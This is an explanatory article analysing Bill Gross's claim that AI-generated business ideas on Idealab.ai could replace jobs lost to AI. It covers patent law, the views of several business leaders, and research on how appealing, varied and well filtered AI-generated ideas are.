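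Some companies publish the details of their inventions to make it harder for others to patent them, according to Slashdot's *This Tiny Website Is Google's First Line of Defense*, which reposted a Wired report. Google runs a free site called TDCommons, where about 150 organisations, including HP, Cisco and Visa, have posted inventions that they don't think are worth the tens of thousands of dollars a patent can cost.

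Idealab.ai could have the same effect on a much larger scale, depending on how much each entry explains. To block a patent on its own, a document has to describe every part of the claimed invention well enough for a skilled person to make it. An entry that only suggests putting cameras on garbage trucks could stop someone from patenting that general arrangement. It would not by itself stop a patent on the method of comparing pictures week by week, although an examiner could combine it with other documents and decide the method was obvious.

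US patent law does not explicitly require prior art to have a human author. The Patent Office asked for public comments in 2024 on whether AI-generated material counts as prior art, but its 2025 guidance deals only with inventors. A founder would be wise to assume that the AI-written entries count.

US inventors have a year to file for a patent after publishing their own invention, but this grace period generally does not cover something that another party published independently. An idea that appeared on Idealab.ai on 19 October 2026 could therefore count against a founder who filed the next day. Ideas that the site generates privately for one visitor are not public, so they do not create this problem unless somebody publishes them.

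Publishing an idea makes it harder for a big company to patent it and shut out the founders Gross wants to help, but it also makes it harder for those founders to get a patent to show investors. Publication could also affect the corporate customers. If the free site has published an idea based on one of 3M's patents, 3M may no longer be able to patent that idea itself.

### Expired and live patents

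Some of the free ideas are built on other people's patents, so a founder has to check whether those patents are still in force. Almost all US patents filed before December 2006 have now expired and are free to use. Many newer ones have lapsed early because their owners stopped paying renewal fees.

Gross cannot license someone else's live patent, so a founder whose idea relies on one has to get a licence from its owner. A founder with a patent of their own may still need that licence. The founder with the new way of spotting cracks, for example, could patent that method and still infringe an older patent on the camera system it runs on. Even when a patent has expired, the modern version of the product may use later improvements that are still protected.

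Patents apply only in the countries that granted them. A company in Cairo does not need a licence to use an invention patented only in the United States, unless it makes or sells the product there.

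## The case that new businesses will replace lost jobs, and the case against

Gross thinks new businesses can replace all the jobs lost to AI. Others expect them to replace only some of those jobs, or very few.

Suppose AI eliminates 1,000 jobs in a town and 100 of the people affected start businesses. Eighty work alone, and the other 20 hire five people each. Counting the owners, the new businesses create 200 jobs, a fifth of the number lost. If they also take customers from older firms, and those firms lay off 60 people, the town has lost 860 jobs overall. Economists call this overall change net job creation, which is the number of jobs added by new and growing firms minus the number lost at shrinking and closing ones. For it to reach zero, the 20 firms that hire would need 48 employees each instead of five.

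### Gross's argument, step by step

Gross has made his argument in pieces, across several interviews and an article. Put together, it has four steps:

1. AI supplies business ideas and makes it cheap to try them.
2. People who would otherwise never have started a business therefore start one.
3. The new businesses hire staff, or at least support their owners.
4. Those jobs and incomes add up to as much work as AI takes away.

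Gross relies partly on history for the first step. In his November article, he wrote that people first use a new technology to do old things more cheaply, and that the winners use it to do new things. Electricity cut factories' power bills, but it also let owners rebuild their factories around the assembly line. He also cited METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of a task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. In 2025, it found that the length of the tasks AI agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. A founder without staff can therefore hand more of the market research, coding and prototype building to AI each year.

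The METR finding is a problem for the third step, though, because an AI agent that can do a day of skilled work makes it easier to start a business but also gives the owner less reason to hire anyone. Gross's argument requires tools that can supply the skills a founder lacks but can't do the work of the people the founder would otherwise hire.

Pringle cited a Gallup poll in which more than six in ten Americans wanted to run their own company, and wrote that many don't know where to start. If that is the main obstacle, a free list of ideas matched to a person's résumé could have a large effect. But something else, such as a mortgage, may be holding these people back.

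The fourth step has the least behind it. Brady reported the 100 million jobs as a goal, not as the result of a calculation.

### A million employers or 30 million people working alone

Starting a million companies is the easier part of the October goal. Getting them to average 100 employees each is harder, since most new businesses are far smaller. Americans filed more than 3 million business applications in the first half of 2026, according to Axios (2026), which is about a million every two months. A business application is a request for a US tax number for a new business, and many never lead to an operating firm.

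The November version, 30 million one-person companies in the United States, avoids that difficulty because nobody has to hire. But the Census Bureau already counted nearly 30 million American businesses without employees in 2022, many of them side jobs that bring in little money. Gross hopes all 30 million of his companies would be very profitable, which would be new.

He expects this to reduce inequality. He told Pringle that AI can be a "leveling tool" and that the small companies would together be "bigger than the biggest company" while spreading the wealth among many more people. But they could match the biggest company's sales without earning their owners a living. Walmart and Amazon each sell roughly $700 billion a year, which 30 million businesses could match with sales of about $23,000 each.

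Spreading wealth is harder than spreading income. Pringle pointed out that the richest 1% of American households own more than half of the stock market, and the top 0.01% hold a little over $16 trillion of the $64.4 trillion total. A one-person company can give its owner a good income. But to narrow the wealth gap, owners would also have to save a lot of that income or sell their businesses, and a business that depends entirely on one person is hard to sell.

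Gross also said that 30 million such companies "would really do a lot for taxation". That is true if the owners earn money they would not otherwise have had. Someone who loses a $60,000 job and then makes $60,000 working alone pays roughly the same tax as before, so the business replaces the lost tax revenue without adding to it.

The claim about the national debt comes from Pringle's summary of his views, not from a quotation. On the generous assumption that 30 million owners each earned an extra $50,000 and paid a fifth of it in federal tax, the government would collect $300 billion more a year. The federal deficit was about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, so the debt would still grow, though more slowly.

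### Altman, Cuban and Bezos

Several well-known business leaders are as enthusiastic as Gross about starting companies with AI, for their own reasons, but most support only the first half of his argument.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in September that AI is bringing the revenge of the "idea guy", the would-be entrepreneur who has a plan but can't write code. He said he used to find such people ridiculous, like someone who has an idea for a song and needs "that guy with the guitar to make it for me". Now he wants to invest in people who understand their users very well but can't code at all.

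Altman's reason is that AI has made much smaller markets worth serving. He described a man who used one of OpenAI's models to write software for one task in "this tiny corner of this tiny industry" and sold it to 50 people for about $500 a month. If each customer pays that much, he takes in about $300,000 a year. Altman said the software would once have cost millions to develop, so no sensible company would have made it.

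This is good evidence for Gross in one respect. A business that serves customers nobody served before takes little work away from anyone else, so most of the work it adds is a net gain. But a market of 50 customers can support an owner and perhaps one or two employees, not 100, so the evidence fits the November version of his claim much better than the October one. Altman also said that anyone who wants a company now has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", meaning his company's new model, GPT-6 Astra. If the model can do employees' work, new companies will have less need to hire people.

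Altman expects AI to eliminate fewer jobs than many people predict, but he does not claim that startups will replace the ones that are lost. Mint's *Sam Altman’s ‘chronic disappointment’ with MBA students* quotes him doubting that there will be "a job apocalypse in the way that many people talk about", although he warned of substantial short-term disruption. He also sells the tools that these founders would use. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* notes that he gave the same Axios reporter a much darker interview days earlier. The two interviews don't strictly contradict each other, since AI could be dangerous and still be useful to founders.

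Mark Cuban, an American billionaire investor, thinks founders have an opportunity because big companies are slow to adopt AI and their leaders don't understand it. In *Mark Cuban Says AI Will Mint the Next ‘Trillionaire in the Basement’*, Small (2026) reports that Cuban demonstrated this to the boss of a food business by having ChatGPT design a rival to the firm's most popular cookie. The boss was swearing within about three minutes. Cuban added that AI still needs a human entrepreneur to guide it.

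Cuban may well be right about the opportunity he describes, but it does less for employment than the one Altman describes. A new cookie company mostly takes sales from an old one. If a startup with 20 employees wins the business of a division with 200, the founder gets rich and 180 jobs disappear. Cuban's prediction of a "trillionaire in the basement" is also nearly the opposite of Gross's hope that AI will spread wealth.

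Entrepreneur's *Jeff Bezos Isn’t Worried About AI Taking Jobs* reports the Amazon founder's prediction that AI will cause a labour shortage. Bezos accepts that a given task may need only a tenth as many workers. But he thinks AI will make invention so much cheaper that opportunities will grow by far more than ten times, and that the extra tasks will employ more people than the old ones did.

This is the only optimistic argument that would lead to Gross's fourth step, but it depends on guesses that demand for new things will grow that fast and that people, not AI, will do the new tasks. Bezos's own startup, Prometheus, which is developing AI for engineers, has about 150 employees, more than Gross's average of 100. But it recently raised $12 billion, and someone starting with a free idea from a website is unlikely to raise that much.

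### Kahn and Lütke in the middle

Kahn likes Gross's project and thinks AI could "supercharge entrepreneurship", but he claims only that new businesses could "partly offset" the losses. He says the "great job apocalypse" has not arrived, but he points to signs that work is getting harder to find. British banks were cutting back-office staff. At Anthropic, junior technical employees had fallen from 27% of new hires to 9% since early 2025, even though the company was growing fast.

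Kahn's "partly" is a much weaker claim than the "any job losses" in the headline above his article. Gross's claim, as the headline puts it, has to hold however many jobs AI removes. Kahn's would be correct whether new businesses replaced one lost job in ten or nine in ten, so it is much easier to defend but less useful to someone deciding how worried to be.

Kahn is cautious because the idea is "just a tiny part" of building a business, as he told Brady, and Gross makes the same point. Kahn said that tools for finding collaborators and getting the work done may matter most. Gross had not finished most of these tools when Idealab.ai launched.

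Tobi Lütke runs Shopify, a Canadian company that sells software for online shops. At Toronto Tech Week, he predicted that because of AI, "companies will be smaller, but there will be vastly more of them," according to BetaKit's *Why Shopify’s CEO thinks the one-person company is “bullshit”*.

Lütke is dismissive of the idea at the centre of Gross's November version, the one-person billion-dollar company. He agrees that one person could now build one, but asked why a founder with that much money would not spend some of it "to have someone else around". He mentioned Wispr, which makes voice dictation software. Wispr said it had grown from seven employees to roughly 60 in a year.

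This is a reasonable guess about very successful founders, who can afford to hire people for companionship. A founder who makes $40,000 a year can't hire someone just because working alone is lonely. Lütke also did not say that total employment would not fall. If the average company shrinks from 20 employees to ten, the economy needs twice as many companies to employ the same number of people. "Vastly more" could mean more than double or less, so his forecast is consistent with new businesses replacing either some or all of the lost jobs.

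Lütke would benefit from the future he describes, since more small companies would mean more customers for Shopify. BetaKit has disclosed that its majority owner is the family office of two former Shopify leaders.

### Why sceptics expect little

The sceptics make three arguments, each against a different step of Gross's reasoning, so he could answer one and still be wrong because of another.

#### Ideas were never scarce

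When Gross launched IdeaMarket in 2014, Griffith wrote that "ideas are a dime a dozen" and that the hard part was everything else, such as raising money, hiring a team, building the product, finding customers and fighting off competitors. Gross readily agreed. Under IdeaMarket's terms, the person who submitted an idea got only 5% of the resulting company, early investors got 10% to 20%, and most of the rest went to the people who did the work.

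*AI can create startups, just not good ones* (The Korea Times, 2026) extends the argument from ideas to cheap tools. The columnist writes that AI has made the mechanics of starting a business nearly free, but "the mechanics were never the barrier that mattered". Drafting contracts, advertisements and business plans is tedious and can be expensive, but it would have stopped few of the founders who were going to build something large.

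On this view, the number of new businesses hardly matters, because a few exceptional ones produce most of the growth. The column cites Jorge Guzman of Columbia Business School and Scott Stern of MIT, who found that only 0.07% of newly registered American firms went public or sold for a meaningful sum within six years. At that rate, a million companies would include 700 such successes, and each would need about 143,000 employees for them to provide all of Gross's 100 million jobs. They would need fewer in practice because ordinary firms employ people too, but the calculation shows why sceptics are unimpressed by a large number of startups.

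Gross has a possible reply in the same column. The economists Vincent Sterk, Petr Sedláček and Benjamin Pugsley found that most of the difference in how fast startups grow comes from factors in place before they open. The business idea is one of those factors. If better ideas turn some would-be small firms into fast-growing ones, Gross could add to the few companies that matter, but if the difference lies mainly in the founders, a database of ideas won't change much.

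#### New firms can grow without hiring

In *As more Americans start businesses, fewer are building companies*, the American business journalist Wink (2026) describes a boom in people working for themselves that has produced few employers. Solo business filings have doubled since 2019, but the number of full-time owners is flat and plans to hire are falling. The article's summary reads, "The side hustle economy is not an employer." The flat number of full-time owners is also a problem for Gross's November version, because a side business does not replace a lost salary.

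Liya Palagashvili, a labour economist at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, suspects that AI has contributed to this. She found that in industries where AI can do much of the work, business applications without early signs of hiring have risen sharply while those from likely employers have fallen, according to Under30CEO's *Solo Business Applications Climb as AI Fills the First Hire*, which draws on a CNBC report. She calls the work preliminary. It does not prove that AI caused the change, and some of these businesses may hire later.

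Alex Willen, one of the founders in the report, runs about 12 online brands without any staff and expects sales of $2.5 million to $3 million this year. His business is close to the very small, very profitable companies Gross describes. But part of Willen's advantage is that he no longer pays for things like product photo shoots, which used to cost him $2,000 to $5,000 each and gave photographers income. And about 80% of his revenue comes through Amazon, so some of the wealth Gross wants to spread still goes to one of the biggest companies.

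Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford and his co-author Zoë Hitzig argue that AI will make the largest firms larger by centralising knowledge. If so, small companies will multiply without replacing the largest ones, and Under30CEO suggests that midsize firms may be squeezed. In October, Gross was counting on firms of that size, with about a hundred employees each.

The evidence on hiring is mixed. Gusto, a payroll company, found that small firms that adopted AI increased their staff by more than similar firms that did not. A business that can serve more customers may need more staff. However, Gusto studied existing companies, and the sceptics are talking about new ones that never hire anyone.

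#### The wrong people would have to become founders

Gross calls AI a leveling tool, but the columnist in The Korea Times thinks it levels some kinds of work and not entrepreneurship. AI helps inexperienced workers the most in customer support, where answers are mostly right or wrong, but running a business doesn't have set answers. When Nicholas Otis of Berkeley and four colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an AI adviser, the best owners improved and the struggling ones did worse. If founders who lose their jobs to AI are more like the struggling owners, free advice and free ideas could harm some of them.

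In its interview with Altman, Axios argued that most people are "doers, not dreamers" and don't feel they have the time or the AI skills to start a company. In its experience, AI makes a real difference for the very small percentage of people who are good at generating ideas or solving problems and can act on them. People who have just lost a salary often can't act on their ideas.

Under30CEO argues that people who start businesses after an AI layoff have an advantage because they already understand the work that AI is automating. Altman, too, wants to fund people who know their users well. A laid-off claims clerk, for example, may know which insurance forms confuse customers. But if the clerk only offers to process claims, they will be competing with the same cheap software that replaced them.

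This third objection is also weaker than it looks on its own, because most people who lose a job have found their next one at a company somebody else founded. The objection becomes serious only if the second one is right and new companies hire very few people. Starting a business would then be one of the few ways to benefit from the boom, and it would suit only a minority.

### Four questions that divide them

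The disagreement comes down to four questions:

1. **Are the ideas good and different from one another?** Gross needs a large supply of distinct businesses that customers will pay for. If the 1.2 million entries contain many copies or weak proposals, the first step of his argument shrinks before anyone has started a company.
2. **Is a lack of ideas what stops people from starting businesses?** Gross's website helps most if it is. Kahn and the sceptics think that money, customers and the work of building a company matter more.
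3. **How many jobs do new businesses create?** Gross's October goal requires an average of 100 each. Lütke expects small teams, while Wink and Palagashvili see more and more founders who show no sign of hiring at all.
4. **Could people who lose jobs to AI move into new businesses?** They could found them or work for them. Even a large number of new jobs would be little comfort to a laid-off office worker if they required different skills, paid much less or appeared in another country.

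## Are AI-generated business ideas good and different from one another?

No one outside Idealab appears to have published a test of the ideas on Idealab.ai. Gross told Brady that the newest models produce "new stuff that's so good, it's incredible", but he hasn't published customer ratings or a count of duplicates.

The best substitute for direct evidence on Gross's ideas is research on ideas from other AI systems. People who read AI-written ideas often like them at least as much as human ones. But AI ideas resemble one another more than human ideas do, and when researchers had experts carry out a set of them, the AI ideas were no longer rated above the human ones.

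### How appealing the ideas are

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written product ideas with ideas from MBA students. Girotra, Meincke, Terwiesch and Ulrich ran the main experiment in May 2023 with GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now very old.

In 2021, before AI writing tools were common, 50 students proposed physical products that college students might buy for $50 or less. The researchers picked 200 of the students' ideas at random. GPT-4 generated 100 more from the same instructions, and another 100 from those instructions plus six ideas that had done well in earlier classes.

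College-age Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product on a five-point scale, with about 20 people rating each idea. The researchers counted "definitely would not purchase" as 0%, "might or might not purchase" as 50% and "definitely would purchase" as 100%. A separate panel rated how novel the ideas were.

| | Students | GPT-4, same instructions | GPT-4, with six examples |
|---|---|---|---|
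| Ideas | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Average purchase score | 40.4% | 46.4% | 49.3% |
| Ideas among the best 40 | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Average novelty score | 40.6% | 36.7% | 36.1% |

The researchers compared 200 ideas from GPT-4 with 200 from the students, and GPT-4 wrote 35 of the best 40. Better sales writing doesn't seem to explain this, because when the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite the students' ideas in its own style, the ideas' average score rose by less than one percentage point.

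The result supports Gross's approach of producing a huge number of ideas, because a company only needs its best one. Terwiesch and colleagues estimate that a human idea costs tens to hundreds of dollars in a corporate setting, compared with the 83 cents Gross paid per idea.

But a purchase score is a fairly weak measure. People can say yes in a survey without spending any money, and a person who answered "might or might not" every time would give every product 50%. The raters also didn't have to consider whether anyone could make the product for $50. It is easier for a student to judge a desk lamp than for anyone to judge a pothole contractor, whose only customer is a city.

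The closest comparison with business ideas comes from a contest that Boussioux and four co-authors studied, which asked for businesses that reuse materials and cut waste. Terwiesch and colleagues report that the ideas people wrote with GPT-4 scored higher than purely human ones on strategic viability but lower on novelty, much the same pattern as in the student products.

### What happened when experts carried the ideas out

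A description of an idea can leave out problems that appear once someone starts work on it. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, using research ideas about language-processing software. Their study did not involve businesses, so it can only suggest what might happen to a founder.

They recruited 43 experts and randomly assigned each one an idea from their preferred topics. Human researchers had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. The experts spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust details, such as which data to use, but had to keep the central method. Other experts reviewed the finished work without knowing whether a person or a model had proposed the idea.

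Before anyone carried out the ideas, reviewers rated the AI ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Afterwards, the AI ideas fell to 4.1, while the human ideas stayed at 4.8. The overall score fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for AI ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for human ideas.

The AI ideas' scores fell so much further than the human ideas' scores that chance is an unlikely explanation, so the study does show that the AI ideas looked better on paper than they turned out to be. The AI ideas also finished slightly behind, but with only 43 projects that gap could easily be luck, so the study does not show that the human ideas were better in the end.

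Si and colleagues also found that early ratings were mostly poor predictors of the later ones. The AI ideas that reviewers had found most exciting on paper even tended to be less exciting once someone had carried them out. The entries that sound most exciting on Idealab.ai may also turn out to be less exciting in practice.

Founders have some advantages over the experts in the study. They choose their own idea, and they can drop its central method as soon as customers dislike it. But a business can fail in ways that a research project can't, for example because the rent is too high or a competitor cuts its prices. Fable and GPT-6 may also identify practical problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed in 2024. I expect a gap for businesses too, but we can't estimate its size from this study.

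### How researchers measure similarity

Nobody can read 1.2 million ideas and remember which ones match, so researchers use software. A program called an embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction. The usual measure, cosine similarity, depends on the angle between two arrows:

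similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Here A · B means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |A| and |B| are the lengths of the arrows. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, because they point in nearly the same direction. The lists (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles and score 0. Terwiesch and colleagues used much longer lists, with 512 numbers for each idea.

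*Prompting Diverse Ideas* (Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch, 2024) gives examples of similarity scores from the same task of inventing products for students. A battery-heated mug and a desk lamp with a study timer scored 0.36, while two small clothing repair kits with different names scored 0.82. After some testing, the researchers treated any pair scoring above 0.8 as the same idea.

That cut-off only works with their embedding model. Similarity scores from other models aren't directly comparable, and some models give a score of 0.7 to two clearly different answers to the same question. If Gross published a similarity figure for his database, it would be hard to interpret unless he also named the model and gave some example pairs.

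A collection's average similarity can also stay low when many of its ideas are copies. For example, 200 unrelated ideas might have an average similarity of 0.22. Replacing half of them with exact copies of the other half would make half the collection worthless to a founder, but it would raise the average only to about 0.224, because only 100 of the 19,900 possible pairs would be copies. A useful audit of Idealab.ai would therefore have to count near-copies as well.

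### Models repeat themselves and one another

In the student product experiment, the students' ideas had an average similarity of 0.22, while GPT-4's had 0.41 or 0.43, depending on the instructions. Most of the gap remained when Terwiesch and colleagues had a model rewrite all the ideas in one style, so the difference came mainly from the products.

They found the same pattern in data from three other research teams. In the contest about reusing materials, the problems that people identified on their own had an average similarity of 0.25, compared with 0.45 to 0.64 for those they identified with GPT-4's help.

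Newer models mostly did better, but OpenAI's o3-mini, from January 2025, was more repetitive than the GPT-4 of March 2023 and kept proposing desk organisers. No single model matched the students. A mixture of ideas from four companies' models came close enough that the difference could be chance, but it was barely more varied than the best of the four models alone. So Gross's use of both Fable and GPT-6 may make his list less dependent on one model's quirks without adding much variety beyond that.

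In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic about mixing models. They gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two models both wrote "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself". The match is less surprising because both are Qwen models.

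Two answers to the same request can score as similar even when their ideas clearly differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that such pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original data, 61% of all pairs scored above 0.8, even under a setting meant to increase variety. The repetition is therefore real but smaller than it first appeared.

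Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that no one had measured how much people's answers to the same requests would vary. They ran a small online survey to find out, but suspected that AI had written most of the replies.

Their most useful result for judging Idealab.ai comes from asking models for a metaphor about time. Among 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. Others compared it to a pickpocket, a glacier or a candle. If business ideas follow this pattern, the database has many versions of some obvious businesses and a long tail of rarer ones. A founder who searches past the obvious results could still find something unusual.

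Repetition also matters less if the missing ideas are bad. Terwiesch and colleagues found that the students' ideas tended to be less popular the further they were from anything GPT-4 proposed. The students and GPT-4 also produced the same number of ideas that were above the middle on both novelty and purchase score. These findings are somewhat reassuring for a person looking for one good product, but less so for Gross, who wants a million companies and needs many different things for them to sell.

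### Would 31 methods and 17 million documents help?

The documents and the methods probably both help make the ideas more varied, and the documents should help more. Terwiesch and colleagues tried several ways of getting more varied products from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. Their diversity score is 1 minus the average similarity, so a higher score means more variety.

| Source of 100 product ideas | Diversity score |
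|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, writing as 20 different invented people | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems that students had identified | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, following random design rules | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, after reading random Shakespeare sonnets | 0.686 |
| GPT-4o, with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, making its ideas bolder twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, starting afresh for each idea | 0.452 |

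A complaint on Reddit or a product recall gives the model a problem that people actually have, as the students' problems did. Because the model doesn't have to come up with the problem, it is less likely to return to the same few. But the sonnets added almost nothing, so a document has to be relevant to help. Starting over for each idea produced the least variety, presumably because the model gave its most obvious answer every time. The same could happen with Gross's ideas wherever many documents describe the same problem.

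Whether Gross's methods made the ideas more varied depends on how he used them. If he had the model apply one method at a time, each would work somewhat like a design rule and push the model toward new ideas. If he gave it the whole list and let it select a method, the list would be closer to general advice. When Meincke and colleagues gave GPT-4 a *Harvard Business Review* article on brainstorming, its ideas became slightly more alike, with an average similarity of 0.387 instead of 0.377. Gross's budget suggests that he usually gave the model the whole list.

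Clever prompting also has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues gave models instructions such as to write as a poet known for startling images. The answers varied much more by the embedding measure, but when another model counted the ideas in them, the effective number of ideas per topic rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance.

Meincke and colleagues estimated how many different ideas a model can produce before it runs out. They looked at how often ideas were repeated, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by catching some, marking them, throwing them back and seeing how often they catch a marked fish again. The researchers estimated that GPT-4 could produce about 3,700 different product ideas for students with a basic request, and about 4,700 when told to draft short ideas, make them bolder and more different, and then describe them.

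This gives a rough check on Gross's total. If a model picks at random from T equally likely ideas and does so N times, it will produce about T × (1 − e^(−N/T)) different ones, where e is about 2.718. Suppose each market that Gross's documents cover has room for 4,700 ideas, like cheap products for students:

- With 100 such markets, 1.2 million entries would contain about 433,000 different ideas.
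- With 300 markets, they would contain about 808,000.
- With 1,000 markets, they would contain about 1.06 million.

Unless Gross removed duplicates before counting, the number of different ideas would be lower than 1.2 million, because models generate some ideas much more often than others. Seventeen million documents should cover many markets, so several hundred thousand different businesses seems a reasonable guess, which would still be far more than any founder could read.

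Generating more ideas does produce some that differ from the earlier ones. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased GPT-4o's output from 100 ideas to 1,000, its best match for each student idea became steadily more similar, with no sign of levelling off. The students' most unusual ideas remained the hardest to match.

### Picking the good ones

Suppose one in 1,000 of Idealab.ai's ideas is excellent, or 1,200 in total, and a filter passes 90% of those and 5% of the rest. About 61,000 ideas would pass, and about 1,080 of them would be excellent. The filter would raise the share of excellent ideas from one in 1,000 to about one in 57, but a founder who picked at random from the ideas that pass would still almost always get an ordinary one.

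The table shows two ways of improving the filter. All the figures are assumptions.

| Filter | Excellent ideas kept | Other ideas kept | Share of survivors that are excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly passes 5% | 1,080 | 59,940 | 1.8% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly passes 5% | 1,200 | 59,940 | 2.0% |
| Catches 90%, wrongly passes 0.5% | 1,080 | 5,994 | 15.3% |

Filtering out more of the ordinary ideas helps far more than catching every excellent one, because there are so many ordinary ideas. Running the same filter twice would work only if it made different mistakes the second time, and a model that rates a bad idea highly once will probably do so again.

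Real filters are unlikely to be this good. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of hundreds of answers and compared them with scores from AI judges. The AI scores matched the human ones less well when the answers were of similar quality. Choosing among good ideas requires this kind of close comparison, so an AI judge may be much less useful for picking the best idea than for throwing out nonsense. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research showing that the reliability of AI judges varies a lot from task to task, so people need to check them each time.

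Professional investors also find it hard to predict which founders will succeed. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested both investors and models on this task. Picking at random would have been right 1.9% of the time. Y Combinator, an American startup programme, did 1.7 times as well, and top venture capital firms did 2.9 times as well, or about 5.5%. The model DeepSeek-V3 did more than six times as well as random picking, or a little over 11%.

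That is impressive, although nearly nine in ten of the model's picks still failed. The model also predicted success from information about founders, which a score for a stored idea can't include because nobody knows yet who will use the idea. Idealab.ai's résumé search could make up for some of this if it judged how well a person suits an idea instead of just matching keywords.

Asking customers to rate the ideas would be better than asking a model, but it would take a lot of people. Twenty ratings for each of 1.2 million ideas is 24 million ratings. At 40 ratings a person, as in the student product experiment, Gross would need 600,000 people. If an AI filter first cut the list to 61,000 ideas, he would need about 30,500 people, fewer than used the site in its first month. But they would have to be likely customers for the products, and many of the site's visitors are hoping to sell something.

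Gross advises large companies to use customer interviews, prototypes and paid trials, and the same advice suits a founder using the free site. For example, the founder learns more from a city official paying for one street repair than from any score.

### When several founders choose the same idea

If 1,000 people each started a business from a randomly chosen entry among the 1.2 million, probably no two would pick the same one. But people don't choose at random. If all 1,000 chose from the 5,000 most attractive entries, about 100 pairs of founders would share an idea. Near-copies in the database would add to the overlap, since two people could pick different entries and end up running the same business.

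Better filtering makes crowding worse. A public score that really identified the best 1,000 ideas would send most ambitious visitors to those 1,000.

Gross replied to Pringle that founders will adapt a shared idea to different markets. This is true of businesses that have to be near their customers. Two road-repair firms rarely compete if they work in different parts of a country, let alone in different countries. Differences in language and law also protect founders. For example, software for filing Egyptian taxes wouldn't compete with a Venezuelan version.

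His answer works much less well for products sold online everywhere, or for marketplaces, where buyers go where the sellers already are and one site often gets most of the trade. It also fails when the market is tiny. Altman's example was a man whose software brought in about $300,000 a year from 50 customers. If ten founders pursued that idea and split the customers evenly, each would take in $30,000, and none could hire anyone. The customers might get a better price, but the other nine businesses would add very little work.

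Founders may also change their ideas less than Gross expects if they ask AI to make the changes. When Terwiesch and colleagues told GPT-4o to make 100 different products bolder, and then bolder again, the products became more alike, and many ended up with added scents. Idealab.ai offers to refine a visitor's plan, so two founders who start with the same entry and accept the model's improvements could end up with similar plans. Their plans are more likely to differ if they talk to their own customers first and then bring the model a specific problem to solve.

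Gross could reduce crowding fairly cheaply by showing how many people in a visitor's country have already saved an idea. Seeing that number would discourage a software founder from pursuing a crowded idea. It would also help two founders in distant cities find each other, which Gross says he wants.

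## Is a lack of ideas what stops people from starting businesses?

Gross has argued for more than a decade that the idea is not the most important part of a startup. In his TED talk *The single biggest reason why start-ups succeed* (2015), he compared 100 Idealab companies with 100 others, including Airbnb, Uber and the failed online shop Pets.com. He scored each company on five factors and calculated how much of the difference between success and failure each factor accounted for. Timing came first at 42%, followed by the team and its execution at 32%, the idea at 28%, the business model at 24% and funding at 14%.

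These figures add up to 140%, so they can't be shares of a single whole. Gross didn't explain the calculation, but the total makes sense if he measured each factor separately. Suppose two companies with good timing and a good team succeed, and two companies with neither fail. Either factor alone perfectly separates the successes from the failures, so each would score 100%. Real factors overlap too, because a good idea attracts good people and good people attract funding. Gross's ranking could still be right, but the 28% doesn't mean that a company owes 28% of its success to its idea.

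A bigger problem is that Gross scored the companies by how he "felt" they did on each factor, when he already knew which ones had succeeded. Timing is especially easy to judge from the outcome. He gave Airbnb credit for launching in a recession, when people needed money badly enough to rent a room to a stranger. If Airbnb had failed, the same recession would have been an obvious explanation, since people travel less when they are short of money.

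Some of Gross's examples are more convincing. His *My 25 lessons learned* describes Z.com, an online entertainment company that Idealab started around 2000 with the comedians Chris Rock and Adam Sandler. Only about 20% of its potential audience had broadband, and viewers had to install extra software to watch anything. YouTube succeeded a few years later, after broadband had passed 50%. Anyone could have looked up the broadband figure in 2000, so this explanation doesn't rely on hindsight.

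If timing matters as much as Gross thinks, his database will become outdated. Some ideas that are too early now will be right in 2030, and others will be too late by then. He would have to rerun the system every so often, and the first run cost about $1 million.

In 2014, Gross also had thousands of ideas in a spreadsheet but could start perhaps four companies a year. "Great entrepreneurs are the scarce resource," he said, as quoted in Built In LA's *Idealab CEO Bill Gross launches IdeaMarket* (2014). Idealab's record fits this. In its first 25 years it came up with more than 5,000 ideas and started about 150 companies, or one for every 33 ideas. Many of the others were presumably bad, but even a firm with its own money and staff had more ideas than it could use. Gross likewise wrote in his November 2026 article that the hard part comes after the idea.

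### IdeaMarket, the first attempt at a million companies

In September 2014 Gross opened IdeaMarket, a website where people could post ideas for companies and others could offer to build them. According to the IT History Society, which keeps records on computing companies, the site aimed to create a million companies and 10 million jobs within 20 years. Gross now expects 100 million jobs from the same number of companies, which raises the average from ten jobs per company to 100.

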